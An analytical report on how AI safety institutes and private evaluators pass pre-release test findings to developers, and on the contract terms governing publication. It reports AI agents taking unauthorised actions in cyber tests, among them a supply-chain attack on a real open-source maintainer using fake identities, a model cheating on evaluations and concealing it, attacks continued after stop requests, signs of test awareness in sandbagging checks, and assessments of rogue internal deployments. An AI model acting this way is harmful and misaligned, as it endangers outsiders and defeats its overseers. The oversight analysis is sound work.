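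Some British officials suspected that the Trump administration had asked Anthropic to do this, but had no confirmation. A Russian-language account of the Financial Times story, Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, adds that the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the British government, had already ordered an urgent assessment of the risk of losing access to the newest models. Anthropic declined to comment. At the launch, it had said it was coordinating with the US government to give more partners at home and abroad access as quickly as possible.

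On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from the British institute until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*. A senior US official told Politico that the White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure before the companies shared the models with America's partners. The official added that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out".

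A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. OpenAI declined to comment. Officials in London played down the effect and said the two countries were working closely on the issue. Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, had already acknowledged in a letter to a parliamentary committee that the institute lacked access to Anthropic's latest model. He also said it had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release and still had early access to some of the world's most capable models.

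These accounts are compatible if the White House was asking for American agencies to test first, not for the British to be excluded altogether. The agencies might have finished with GPT-6 Astra in time for the institute to test it, but not with Mythos 5.1. Nobody has published the dates that would settle this. The official's claim of a consistent policy also does not resolve a question Ticong raised before the request became public. The US government had reviewed the earlier Mythos 5 and restricted it to selected American organisations, but the British institute could still test it.

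The White House request is a better explanation than Anthropic's August pause of some external cyber evaluations, although Anthropic has not confirmed that the request was the reason. The company paused those evaluations after the institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions in its tests. A pause for that reason could have delayed the British work on Mythos 5.1, but it would not explain why American organisations received the model.

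By 11 October the White House was reversing its decision to block British testing, according to a Telegraph report relayed in Butcher's *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (2026). No official confirmation has come to light. On 1 December the institute published a cyber test of GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra with their safeguards disabled, as Help Net Security reported in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Testers usually need a developer's help to disable safeguards, so OpenAI was probably still cooperating closely. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that the institute planned further tests with other companies' models, but doesn't name the companies or say whether the institute would get the models before launch.

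### What late access costs

If the British institute receives a model after American agencies have tested it, its findings may come too late to affect the launch decision. Suppose a developer finishes a model on 1 March and plans to release it on 12 April. American agencies test it for 30 days, the most that Trump's June order allows before other trusted partners get a model. The British institute then receives it on 31 March, leaving it 12 days before the release. Nobody has said that the White House request used this 30-day period, but the example gives a sense of how long the delay could be.

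The institute's light tests take one to two weeks, so its report would reach the developer between 7 and 14 April, from five days before the launch to two days after it. If those tests found something worrying and the institute moved on to standard testing, the second report would arrive after the launch, between 14 and 28 April. If the institute had started on 1 March alongside the Americans, it would have finished both rounds by 29 March, leaving the developer at least two weeks to strengthen a safeguard or postpone the release.

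The institute could save some time by testing a proxy, its term for an earlier model similar to the one the developer will release. In 2024 its staff were considering this but had not decided how similar a proxy must be. The developer would also have to share the earlier model, and the White House might object to that too.

After a launch, the institute can test the public version without anyone's permission, but this is a poor substitute. Fable 5.1, for example, is generally available and has the same underlying model as Mythos 5.1, but it blocks some of the sensitive work that Mythos allows. Testers using it could learn a lot about how well the blocks work, but much less about what the model can do without them.

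Late findings are still useful to people defending themselves against a model. When the institute published its December results, the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cyber defence agency, published a companion post urging British organisations to revisit their risk assessments. The centre had helped review the security of the test network and must have known the results before the public did.

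## What the published test reports show about delivery

In late 2024 the American and British institutes jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. For each model they published a short summary and a much longer technical report, which together include a few lines about when the company learned the results. Both models are now obsolete, but their scores still help show what the companies could have known before launch.

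### The joint tests of 2024

US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* covers biology, cyberattacks, software and AI development, and the strength of the model's safeguards. The institutes ran separate tests and compared the new model with the earlier Sonnet and two OpenAI models. Their second summary, *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, covers the same areas except safeguards.

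| Test | Upgraded Sonnet | Best comparison model | o1 | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: 40 public cyber challenges | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| UK: cyber tasks, "technical non-expert" level | 90% | 82% | 79% | 90% |
| UK: cyber tasks, "apprentice" level | 36% | 29% | 36% | 46% |
| US: improving machine-learning models | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| UK: software engineering | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
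| UK: general reasoning | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

The American cyber challenges came from public hacking competitions. In each challenge, the model had to find a short piece of text hidden in a target system, and the testers counted the challenge as solved if it succeeded in at least one of ten attempts. The British institute used 47 challenges, 32 of them developed privately, and graded them by the skill they demand. An apprentice on its scale has one to three years of professional experience.

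Sonnet's cyber results were close to those of the older models. It solved 13 of the 40 American challenges, against 14 for the best comparison model. According to the technical report by US AISI and UK AISI, the British set had 14 challenges at apprentice level, so Sonnet's 36% success rate there means it solved five, against four (29%) for the best comparison model.

o1 did better on the American set. It solved 18 challenges, including every one that any comparison model had solved and three in cryptography that none of them had. It did worse than the upgraded Sonnet on the British cyber and software tests, but the version the institutes received had trouble using tools and formatting its answers. The testers worked around these faults and warned that a better-tuned version might score higher.

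In biology, the American institute gave the models multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory research. Sonnet mostly scored well below human experts, though with specialised software it slightly beat them on questions about DNA and protein sequences. With similar software, o1 came close to the experts on those questions.

The most serious finding was that both institutes could routinely get past the versions of Sonnet's safeguards they tested, as earlier researchers had with other AI systems. Anthropic could have used this finding before the launch if it reached the right people in time.

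### From the testers to the companies

Both summaries say that the institutes shared "the findings" with the company before the public release, but the technical reports refer to "initial findings". The companies may therefore have received something less complete or less accurate than what the public read later.

According to the technical report on Sonnet, staff used a limited period of access to run trial versions of the tests, fix problems with the set-up and run the full set. They then reviewed the results and prepared a report. Anthropic probably received that report or a briefing based on it, and the institutes then revised the text for publication.

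The institutes had reason to revise their results. The British team acknowledged that it had not attempted some software tasks the intended number of times and might have recorded some technical faults as failures by the model, though it believed it had dealt with most of these problems. In the o1 exercise, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) found faults after running the full set of tests, adjusted their set-up and ran all the tests again. If OpenAI received results before the second run, its figures would have been less reliable than those from the second run. The institutes did not say which figures OpenAI received, or whether they sent it corrections.

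The published reports give little detail about who received the results. The o1 report names only "OpenAI", and the introduction to the Sonnet report names only "Anthropic", without mentioning a person, position or board at either company. The findings most likely went first to the staff who had arranged the testing, since they were already in contact with the institutes, but no document confirms this.

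"Before release" is also vague, because the summaries don't give dates for the period of access or the handover of results. Anthropic could have heard about the weakness in its safeguards on 21 October, with one day to decide whether to go ahead with the launch, or in late September, with several weeks to strengthen them and ask for another test.

Only the publication dates are clear. Anthropic released Sonnet on 22 October 2024, and the institutes published their report 28 days later, on 19 November. One passage in the technical report puts the release on 10 October, but this looks like a slip, because the introduction gives 22 October and the model's identifier contains that date. o1 was released on 5 December, and the report on it followed 13 days later, on 18 December. The second report reuses much of the wording of the first, which may be why it came out sooner after the release.

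The delay doesn't show that either company held up publication. The institutes had a long technical document to finish, and neither summary mentions a review by the company. The dates also don't show whether the developers had a right to comment or redact.

Some officials outside the institutes saw results too. Cyber specialists from the NSA and CISA read transcripts of o1's attempts at the American challenges and gave opinions on its strengths and limits. The transcripts record each step the model took, so both agencies had more detail than the published scores contain, and perhaps more than OpenAI's executives had. Specialists from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped with the biology tests.

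The two institutes also exchanged working material. To test Sonnet's safeguards, the American team used a method the British team had developed privately against the earlier Sonnet. The published report disguises the methods, presumably to keep readers from copying them. Anthropic would have needed a fuller version to fix the weaknesses, and probably got one.

### Gaps in the two reports

The institutes tested pre-release versions of both models and warned that an updated version might give different results. The warning matters especially for o1, because the tested version lacked some of the protections OpenAI planned for the public one. Readers can't tell from the reports how far the findings applied to the released versions.

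OpenAI faced the same difficulty with its own tests. In the web version of the o1 system card, OpenAI (2024) said it had tested a near-final version of the model for severe risks. It judged that the results still applied to the released model because the later changes were small improvements to formatting and instruction following. This may well be right, but the institutes did not identify the version they tested, so readers cannot apply OpenAI's argument to the government results.

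The British institute withheld its biology findings on both models, saying it was "not publishing its findings in this domain at this time". This left a large gap in the published results, because the American questions dealt with practical research and, as the Sonnet report acknowledges, did not test knowledge of biological weapons. The British institute may have withheld its findings because its tests covered more dangerous material or because it wanted to protect its methods. It may still have sent the findings to Anthropic and OpenAI.

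Both technical reports also state that they do not judge whether the model is safe or appropriate for release. This disclaimer is fair because the institutes tested a narrow set of abilities for a limited time, and it prevents a company from presenting the tests as government approval. But it also leaves a reader inside the company to decide how much a finding matters, and the answer may depend on whether that reader is an engineer, a safety lead or an executive.

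Some of the figures are inconsistent. In the o1 technical report, the introduction to the cyber tests gives o1 46% on apprentice-level tasks, level with the best comparison model. The results section and the public summary give 36%, which is probably correct. The upgraded Sonnet's scores also changed between the two reports, from 36% to 46% on the British apprentice tasks and from 57% to 49% on the American machine-learning tasks. The British institute had 14 apprentice tasks in the first report and 13 in the second, which may explain part of the change on those tasks. Shifts of this size make it more important to know which figures a company had when it approved a launch.

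OpenAI published its o1 system card on 5 December, the day it released the model. In the card, OpenAI (2024) wrote that the two institutes had evaluated a version of o1 but that their results were "not included in this report". The company already had the initial findings. It may have thought it wrong to publish preliminary government results, or the institutes may have asked it to wait for their own report.

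### What a director could have learned

An Anthropic director who relied only on these documents would have had no government findings when the company launched Sonnet. Four weeks later, she would have read that two governments had repeatedly bypassed the safeguards they tested, and that someone at her company had known before the launch. She would not have learned who knew, what they did about it, or whether the released version was any stronger.

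She could at least have asked management. She could also have asked for the unpublished British biology results, although the institute might have restricted who could see them.

An OpenAI director would have learned less about protection against misuse, because the institutes did not test o1's safeguards. He would have read in the summary that o1 was roughly level with earlier models, except in cryptography, where it was more capable. He would also have read that o1 solved 45% of the American cyber challenges, but not that it had ten attempts at each. The technical report gives an average success rate of about 35% on a single attempt. The 45% figure is the better guide to the risk from an attacker who can keep trying, but a director could easily mistake it for the single-attempt rate.

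### The companies' accounts of 2025

The companies' posts of 12 September 2025 about their work with the institutes contain much more about what happened to the findings than the 2024 reports do.

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes two projects. In the first, the American centre examined ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer on the user's behalf. The centre received early access and later tested the released product. In July its staff found two security flaws that could have let a skilled attacker take over the computer session and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI says it received the findings immediately and fixed the flaws within one business day.

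This is the fastest fix in any of these documents, and it came after the product's release. An agreement that required only a report before launch would not have covered it. The centre's staff first thought that attackers could not exploit the flaws, but changed their minds after more work. OpenAI says it heard immediately, but it is referring to the working attacks, so the staff may not have reported the flaws while they seemed harmless. An agreement would need to specify whether evaluators must report a suspected flaw or can wait until they have proved that it's dangerous.

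In the second project, the British institute began testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025. Staff from the two organizations met about once a week, sometimes with the technical teams responsible for a particular problem. The work continued through the launches of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. OpenAI received more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. Some led it to change the product, and others led it to enforce its rules better or train its automated filters further.

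OpenAI wrote that it had assessed and prioritized ("triaged") these reports, but it did not disclose how many weaknesses remained when either product launched. It relayed the institute's view that the safeguards had become substantially stronger during the work, and that monitoring would probably catch anyone who tried to develop a new way around them.

Anthropic worked in a similar way. According to its *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), both institutes tested several versions of the filters on its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models before deployment, and they found weaknesses before and after deployment. Anthropic's technical team used the findings to strengthen the filters. One finding led the company to restructure its safeguards instead of fixing a single flaw, and it was still working on another when it published the post. Anthropic and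 the institutes were in daily contact at critical times.

A redesign takes time and money, so someone senior to the engineers probably approved it. But neither company's post mentions executives or directors, and findings evidently went through technical teams normally.

Weekly meetings and daily messages deliver findings to the people who can fix the faults, but they don't naturally produce a document for executives to read before they approve a launch. The institutes' work in 2024 ended in a report on each model. Under the 2025 arrangements, a company would have to compile the unresolved findings itself, and if nobody had that job, the executives might hear only that testing was going well.

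The public learned of the 2025 findings largely from the companies' own posts, which UK AISI and NIST both welcomed and directed readers to. The institutes would presumably have objected to a serious misstatement, but they had less reason to object to an omission. Neither company listed findings it had rejected or left unresolved.

### Published and unpublished American evaluations

The American centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026. The known published ones include the two joint reports from 2024 and some evaluations of Chinese models, such as Kimi K3. Nobody outside the centre can calculate what share it has published, because no complete list is available and it's unclear whether the total counts each version of a model separately.

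Some of the remaining evaluations may have been short checks of early versions, with little to interest the public, so the remainder is not a count of suppressed findings. The ChatGPT Agent case also shows that a company can receive a finding and act on it without a public report from the centre. But that case is public only because OpenAI decided to describe it. When neither the centre nor the company publishes anything, outsiders cannot know whether a finding was delivered.

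A public report reaches directors without passing through management and lets them compare their company's model with a rival's. If the results stay private, directors depend on what executives choose to pass on, unless the company's rules or its agreement with the centre entitle them to more.

### The British results of 2026

The British institute published some of its results on American models in 2026, by which time models had improved greatly. In the 2024 Sonnet exercise, every model failed three British cyber challenges that required the skill of an experienced practitioner. In April 2026 the institute tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on harder material. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of the institute's simulations of a whole cyberattack. On the hardest set of separate tasks, it averaged 71.4%,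 against 68.6% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, according to Digital Today, which cited another outlet. These percentages cannot be compared with the 2024 results because the tasks had changed.

Anyone at Anthropic or OpenAI, including the directors, could read these figures and compare the two models, but could not tell from them when either company first received the results.

An incident that the institute disclosed in August is easier to trace. In a cyber exercise, AI agents were supposed to attack a simulated network and retrieve hidden text. The institute had given them internet access and switched off safeguards, and OpenAI explained that the agents had permission to attack only the simulation. The institute recorded 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs. Ticong reports that one agent tried to plant malicious code in a real open-source project, using fake identities to persuade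 the person in charge to accept it. That person refused, and investigators found no real-world harm.

Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) attributes 17 of the actions to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and the other two to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It also identifies recipients who don't appear in the 2024 reports. The institute told GitHub, which hosted the project, and worked with it to remove what the agents had left behind and notify the users the agents had dealt with. These recipients needed to know because the test had affected them directly, whatever the confidentiality terms in the developers' agreements.

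The developers also received details. OpenAI's account describes the agents' instructions and which systems were off limits, so the institute must have briefed it fairly thoroughly. Anthropic said in September that it had not yet completed a separate review of the institute's transcripts, so it had either received the raw records or expected to. The 2024 reports don't show either company receiving such records.

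In response to the incident, the institute tightened internet access in its cyber tests and added live monitoring to stop agents that strayed outside the test, SecurityBrief UK reports. Anthropic also responded by pausing some outside cyber evaluations and strengthening its own containment and monitoring. The institute published an update on its security changes and the remaining work on 1 October, according to AISI's list of posts.

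The British institute had no early access to Mythos 5.1, so it could not check before the launch whether the new model behaved better. In a letter quoted in The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*, the institute said Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had access. Anthropic published its own comparison, in which Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30% of simulated runs, down from roughly 80% for Mythos 5. The company warned that the comparison did not predict real-world behaviour.

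### Conflicting accounts of GPT-6 Astra

The institute tested GPT-6 Astra before its release. On 28 September, several weeks after the launch, it reported that the model carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. A supply-chain attack involves tampering with software that the targets rely on, rather than attacking them directly.

OpenAI had probably received this finding by the launch. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, a post by the security company Socket, reports that the system card published with the model described independent tests in which Astra attempted simulated attacks of this kind and sometimes continued after being asked to stop. If these were the institute's tests, as their subject suggests, OpenAI disclosed the finding weeks before the institute did. The o1 system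 card, by contrast, omitted the institutes' results, so readers had to wait for the official report.

But the launch announcement left the finding out, according to Socket, which sells security products and so has an interest in the danger. The announcement did include OpenAI's own tests, in which GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and Astra never did. The system card reported that outside testers had seen Astra attack targets without permission, but a director who read only the announcement would have concluded that Astra behaved much better than its predecessor.

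Both sets of results could be accurate, because a model can improve on average and still get worse in some situations. OpenAI said in its safety overview that Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate restrictions overall, while the institute measured one kind of violation in a particular simulation. The exception may matter more than the average for a release decision, so a summary for executives or directors would need to include both.

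### Testing after October 2026

On 12 October Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, said the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, in the Indian Express, reports that he did not name all of them. He was confident access would continue, but warned that a country relying on other people's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

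In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), published the same day, UK AISI looked beyond pre-launch tests and argued that risks now emerge earlier, while a model is being developed. A company may use a new model internally for weeks before releasing it, and the August incident showed that a model can affect outsiders while it is still being tested. A finding delivered the day before launch would meet the standard of the 2024 reports but come too late to prevent harm during development or testing.

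## What private evaluators say about their contracts

The government institutes have disclosed little about their agreements, but some private evaluators have described theirs. The non-profit METR has written the most. OpenAI has published passages from the contracts it uses with outside testers.

### The right to approve a report

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) ends with excerpts from its contracts with outside testers. Testers sign a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI reviews and approves what they publish. OpenAI says this is to protect confidential information and get the facts right. It calls the excerpts illustrative, so individual contracts may differ.

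One excerpt lets testers use their findings in research and academic publications on three conditions:

- The use is not commercial.
- It discloses none of OpenAI's confidential information, unless OpenAI has agreed in writing beforehand.
- The testers submit the work to OpenAI and get its written approval before any publication or disclosure.

The last condition gives OpenAI the right to approve publication, and as worded, OpenAI could refuse for any reason. OpenAI says it uses this right to check for confidentiality and accuracy, but the clause doesn't limit it to those purposes. The excerpt also sets no deadline for OpenAI to reply, though the full contract may.

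OpenAI's definition of confidential information includes any model the company hasn't released by the date the tester wants to publish, the model's outputs, and the tester's own findings from using it. A tester who waits until the launch therefore has more freedom. But the definition also covers individual versions of a model, and testers often work with an early version, or one without safeguards, that the public never gets. Findings about those versions could stay confidential long after the launch. Another excerpt, apparently from a different kind of agreement, ends the duty of confidentiality for everything except trade secrets after two years, by which time the model would probably be obsolete.

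The contract's terms are confidential, which helps explain why outsiders have seen so few of them. One excerpt permits disclosures required by law or court order, but the tester must try to limit them and let OpenAI take part in the proceeding. None of the excerpts lets a tester warn a government institute on its own initiative or specifies who at OpenAI should receive the findings. A report to one of OpenAI's directors might not count as disclosure to "others", since directors are part of the company, but a cautious evaluator would want written confirmation.

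METR worked under similar terms when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It disclosed in June that it had signed a standard non-disclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its post (METR, 2026). The two sides had an informal understanding that the team would check for confidential information and intellectual property, not approve conclusions about safety. METR said it did not change its conclusions or soften its tone. But it acknowledged that OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, and it told readers not to rely on the evaluation as formal oversight.

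That right covered the main conclusion of this evaluation. METR tries to measure a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, for instance by extracting hidden source code that contained the answer. Its time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating attempts as failures and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. Discarding those attempts gave an estimate of 71 hours, with a range from 13 to 11,400.

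METR considered none of these figures robust. It relied instead on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, and concluded that the model would not enable fully automated AI research. If the shared scores had supported the opposite conclusion and were still confidential, OpenAI could have stopped METR from publishing it.

There is no sign that OpenAI would have done so. It approved a post reporting that GPT-5.6 Sol had concealed misbehaviour and had a higher detected cheating rate than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up. METR found this somewhat reassuring, because a company that detects and reports fairly obvious misconduct would probably detect worse misconduct too. That reasoning also relied on internal incidents OpenAI had chosen to share.

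METR has also disclosed some of what it removed from an earlier report on GPT-5. Lucas Sato of METR wrote on the forum LessWrong that the redactions included details of an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and context about an interim report that METR gave OpenAI on 1 August 2025. He said none of the redactions affected the report's conclusions or tone. METR published its evaluation on 7 August, the day GPT-5 launched, so OpenAI had preliminary findings six days earlier.

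Letting developers approve reports before publication can mislead readers even if no developer changes a sentence. Suppose evaluators complete 20 assessments, five of them unfavourable, and developers block three of those five. The public sees 17 reports, two of them unfavourable, so the rate of bad results appears to be 12% instead of 25%, even though every published report is accurate. Readers could correct for this only if they knew that the other three assessments existed.

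People outside a company sometimes don't know who tested its models. In a company survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that grades AI developers on safety, one company preferred not to disclose which outside organisations evaluated its models. Outsiders therefore could not ask those organisations whether the company had described their findings fairly. OpenAI named its testers in the survey and said it reports their findings in its system cards "where possible and relevant".

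### Apollo Research and access to a model's reasoning

The best information on the terms accepted by Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers, comes from OpenAI. OpenAI says it reviewed Apollo's report on o1 for confidentiality and accuracy before publication, as it did an assessment of GPT-5 by Irregular, a security company. Apollo therefore seems to have accepted at least a review before publication. OpenAI's general description of its practice suggests that Apollo also needed OpenAI's approval to publish.

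A later Apollo test shows how much a report can depend on non-public material. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes how Apollo checked GPT-5.5 for sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test). Apollo gave the model reason to believe that high scores might lead its developer to block its release or remove some of its knowledge. GPT-5.5 still answered correctly. But Apollo also read the model's reasoning traces, the records of its intermediate thinking, and found moderate or stronger signs in 52% of the samples that the model suspected its alignment was being tested. It found no such signs in the comparison samples.

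If Apollo had seen only the model's answers, it could have reported only the reassuring part of this result. OpenAI says that it gives evaluators the model's reasoning traces when they need them to assess deception, and that METR and Apollo have used them since GPT-5. Under the excerpted contract terms, evaluators would need OpenAI's permission to publish a finding that relied on traces from an unreleased version, though in this case OpenAI itself repeated the unfavorable part of the result.

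The playbook also lists what evaluators should disclose in their reports, "subject to any security or confidentiality concerns". The list includes the claim under test, the model version, the budget, the methods and the checks for cheating, but not the evaluator's contract, its payment or the developer's review. A report could therefore follow every recommendation without disclosing that the developer had approved it. METR supplied this information about GPT-5.6 Sol in a note at the top of its post.

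OpenAI handled disagreement more openly when outsiders reviewed its tests of gpt-oss, a pair of models that anyone can download. The tests examined whether a malicious user could retrain the models to become dangerous in biology or cyberattacks. The experiments were too expensive for most outsiders to repeat, so OpenAI showed METR and other assessors its methods and results over several weeks and collected their recommendations. The reviewers couldn't force OpenAI to adopt these, but it published which ones it had adopted and why it had rejected the rest, so readers, including directors, could see its decisions.

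### Payment and future access

OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors in money, credit for using its models, or both, though some decline. OpenAI says that payment never depends on the result of an assessment. This policy rules out the most direct form of influence, but it can't stop an evaluator from hoping for another contract next year.

METR takes no payment for its evaluations, although developers give it access to their models and free use of them. It has other sources of money, and METR's *Updates* reports that it raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026.

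METR's donors can't give it access to unreleased models. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 reports on particular models or groups of models, 12 of which METR wrote in partnership with a developer. The three without company involvement all concern DeepSeek or Qwen, Chinese models that anyone can download. An evaluator that wants to examine the leading American models before release has to stay on good terms with the few companies that make them.

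*Tech Policy Press* published a proposal for the leading companies to pay into a common assessment fund, starting with a contribution from their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. A shared fund would make an evaluator less dependent on any one company's money, but it would do much less about access, since each company would still control its own models. Brundage and colleagues propose other protections, including compulsory disclosure of financial relationships and a waiting period for people who move between auditors and developers. They also want research into payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit.

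METR's confidentiality rules affect what its staff can say outside the reports. In February 2026, METR (2026) described a policy with six levels of confidentiality. Only the researchers who work on an unreleased model may see its answers, and they refer to it by an animal codename such as "playful-panda". Staff who comment on a developer must rely on public information. Outside official communications, they should avoid sweeping claims that no developer's models can yet do something.

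The policy even warns against confirming that METR doesn't have access to something, because people could then infer what it does have access to. This is sensible, but it means that readers can't infer anything from METR staff's silence about a model. Staff would be just as quiet if they had never seen it, had tested it and found nothing, or had found something serious and were waiting for approval to publish.

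### The Frontier Risk Report

In early 2026 METR tried a different arrangement with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It examined the AI agents that these companies use internally, and asked whether the agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) sets out the procedure, which went as follows:

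1. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including their raw reasoning.
2. Each company also supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how its staff used and monitored AI, and how fast its capabilities were advancing.
3. METR wrote a private report for each company.
4. Each company decided which of its non-public facts METR could disclose.
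5. METR wrote a public report on the industry and sent the companies a draft a week before the planned publication date.

The agreements gave the companies no right to approve the public report. METR told them that it was sharing the draft to notify them, not to ask permission, though it made small corrections and added some information in response to their comments. METR calls these terms a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements, which required it to submit certain reports to companies for review and approval.

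METR judged that the companies' internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not to make them very hard to stop. It expected such deployments to become considerably more robust within months. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the evidence included incidents the companies had reported privately, as well as published ones.

The assessment window ran from 16 February to 16 March, and METR published the report on 19 May. METR did not tie the work to any model launch, so the procedure set no deadline, such as a release decision, for anyone at a company to read the findings and respond.

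#### Withdrawal, redaction and restraint

METR acknowledged that any company could withdraw from the pilot silently at any point before it approved the use of its non-public information. Since METR prepared the private reports before asking for that approval, a company could apparently have read METR's assessment of it and then withdrawn. The four named companies stayed, but if a fifth had joined and withdrawn, the public report would presumably look the same.

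The companies could also redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it admits was a subjective judgement. METR states in the report that, except where noted, the companies redacted nothing important to those conclusions. The redactions did remove some details that supported METR's main claims, which it calls "interesting pieces of color", and the report does not mark these gaps.

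Outsiders can't easily judge the effect of these losses. A reader who trusts METR can accept the conclusions, but someone who wants to check them has less evidence and doesn't know how much is missing. For example, a company might allow METR to report that the company's monitoring "missed some incidents" but remove the number. The conclusion would still hold, but readers couldn't tell whether the monitoring missed three incidents or 300, which would call for different responses.

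METR also says it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. It says its need for good working relationships influenced these omissions, the offer of a silent exit, and the decision not to contest most redactions. It also tried not to invite striking comparisons between the companies. A reader who commented on METR's post concluded that an evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation.

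This seems right about voluntary evaluations in general, but METR chose to disclose these compromises and stands by its conclusions.

The better terms did not immediately become standard. METR published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June, five weeks after the Frontier Risk Report, and OpenAI had to approve the post. The Frontier Risk Report examined several companies' internal use of AI, while the June evaluation examined a single model before its launch. But OpenAI had already taken part in the earlier assessment without being able to block its public report, so it did not require approval for every kind of cooperation. METR has since listed a second risk assessment exercise, for August to October 2026.

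### Who read the private reports

METR's summary of the pilot doesn't name the recipients of the private reports. Neal & Leroy (2026), the law firm that helped METR negotiate the agreements, announced that each company got its own report but didn't name a recipient either. Neither text mentions a board of directors.

METR thanks staff at each company for putting substantial effort into the process, so those staff probably saw the private report or large parts of it. Someone with the authority to release confidential information also had to decide which facts METR could publish. At OpenAI this may have been the communications and legal team that reviewed the GPT-5.6 Sol post. That team is the only recipient inside a company that METR has identified in its accounts of these projects. Its role was to check what the public would read, which did not require it to pass the findings to the people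 responsible for safety.

In an answer published by the OECD, OpenAI wrote that results from third-party assessors such as METR and Apollo inform its model review process. This suggests that the findings reach whoever carries out the review, but the answer leaves unclear whether reviewers get the evaluator's own report or a summary by OpenAI staff, and whether directors see either one.

A director of one of the four companies could learn from the public report in May that METR was worried about agents at frontier companies. She could not necessarily learn how worried it was about her own company's agents, because METR had avoided inviting comparisons and the companies had removed some details. The private report would have been far more useful to her.

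### Reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR also reviews risk reports that Anthropic writes about its own models. For the first of these, in October 2025, Anthropic gave METR a redacted and an unredacted draft, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). A reviewer with both drafts can tell readers of the redacted version whether the missing passages matter.

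In March 2026 METR reviewed two versions, dated 11 February and 3 March, of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers both the report's argument and the redactions for the public version. METR expected Anthropic to update the public text to resemble the March version. METR (2026) promised to publish a new review if the update contained changes that materially affected its opinions. This protected METR from having its name attached to a document it had not endorsed.

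METR was more critical two months later. Anthropic had argued that its models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development, and had given METR extra non-public material to support this. METR (2026) found that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR published both its original review and an updated one, with an appendix on the differences. By 5 November it had published two more reviews of parts of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report.

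Anthropic therefore let a reviewer with access to confidential material publish an unfavourable verdict, and continued to work with it. This is better evidence about Anthropic's conduct than about its contract, since a company may have the right to block a review and choose not to use it. A missing review would also be easier to notice than a missing evaluation that neither side had announced, because Anthropic publishes the report that METR is reviewing and regular readers would expect the review to follow.

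### Confidentiality and guaranteed publication

Security is a good reason for some secrecy, because evaluators are targets too. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents. In March, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models and used a substantial amount of credit. In May, others probed METR's systems and tried to reach internal data through an access point it had exposed by mistake, but failed. METR believes that neither group obtained sensitive information. A breach could do much more harm if the evaluator held unreleased models or notes on how to defeat a company's monitoring.

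The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends maximum transparency by default, with enough information for others to judge a test's quality and, where feasible, repeat it. According to a summary by AISI, the post combines this with "selective disclosure", which means withholding hazardous test questions and techniques for defeating safeguards.

METR considers it "very reasonable" for developers to check reports for accidental disclosure of intellectual property, and says that developers can share more technical detail if they know it won't be passed on. A right to redact specified facts would be enough to protect trade secrets. A company would probably rarely need to suppress the conclusion that a model is dangerous to protect one, though a very specific conclusion might reveal how the model works.

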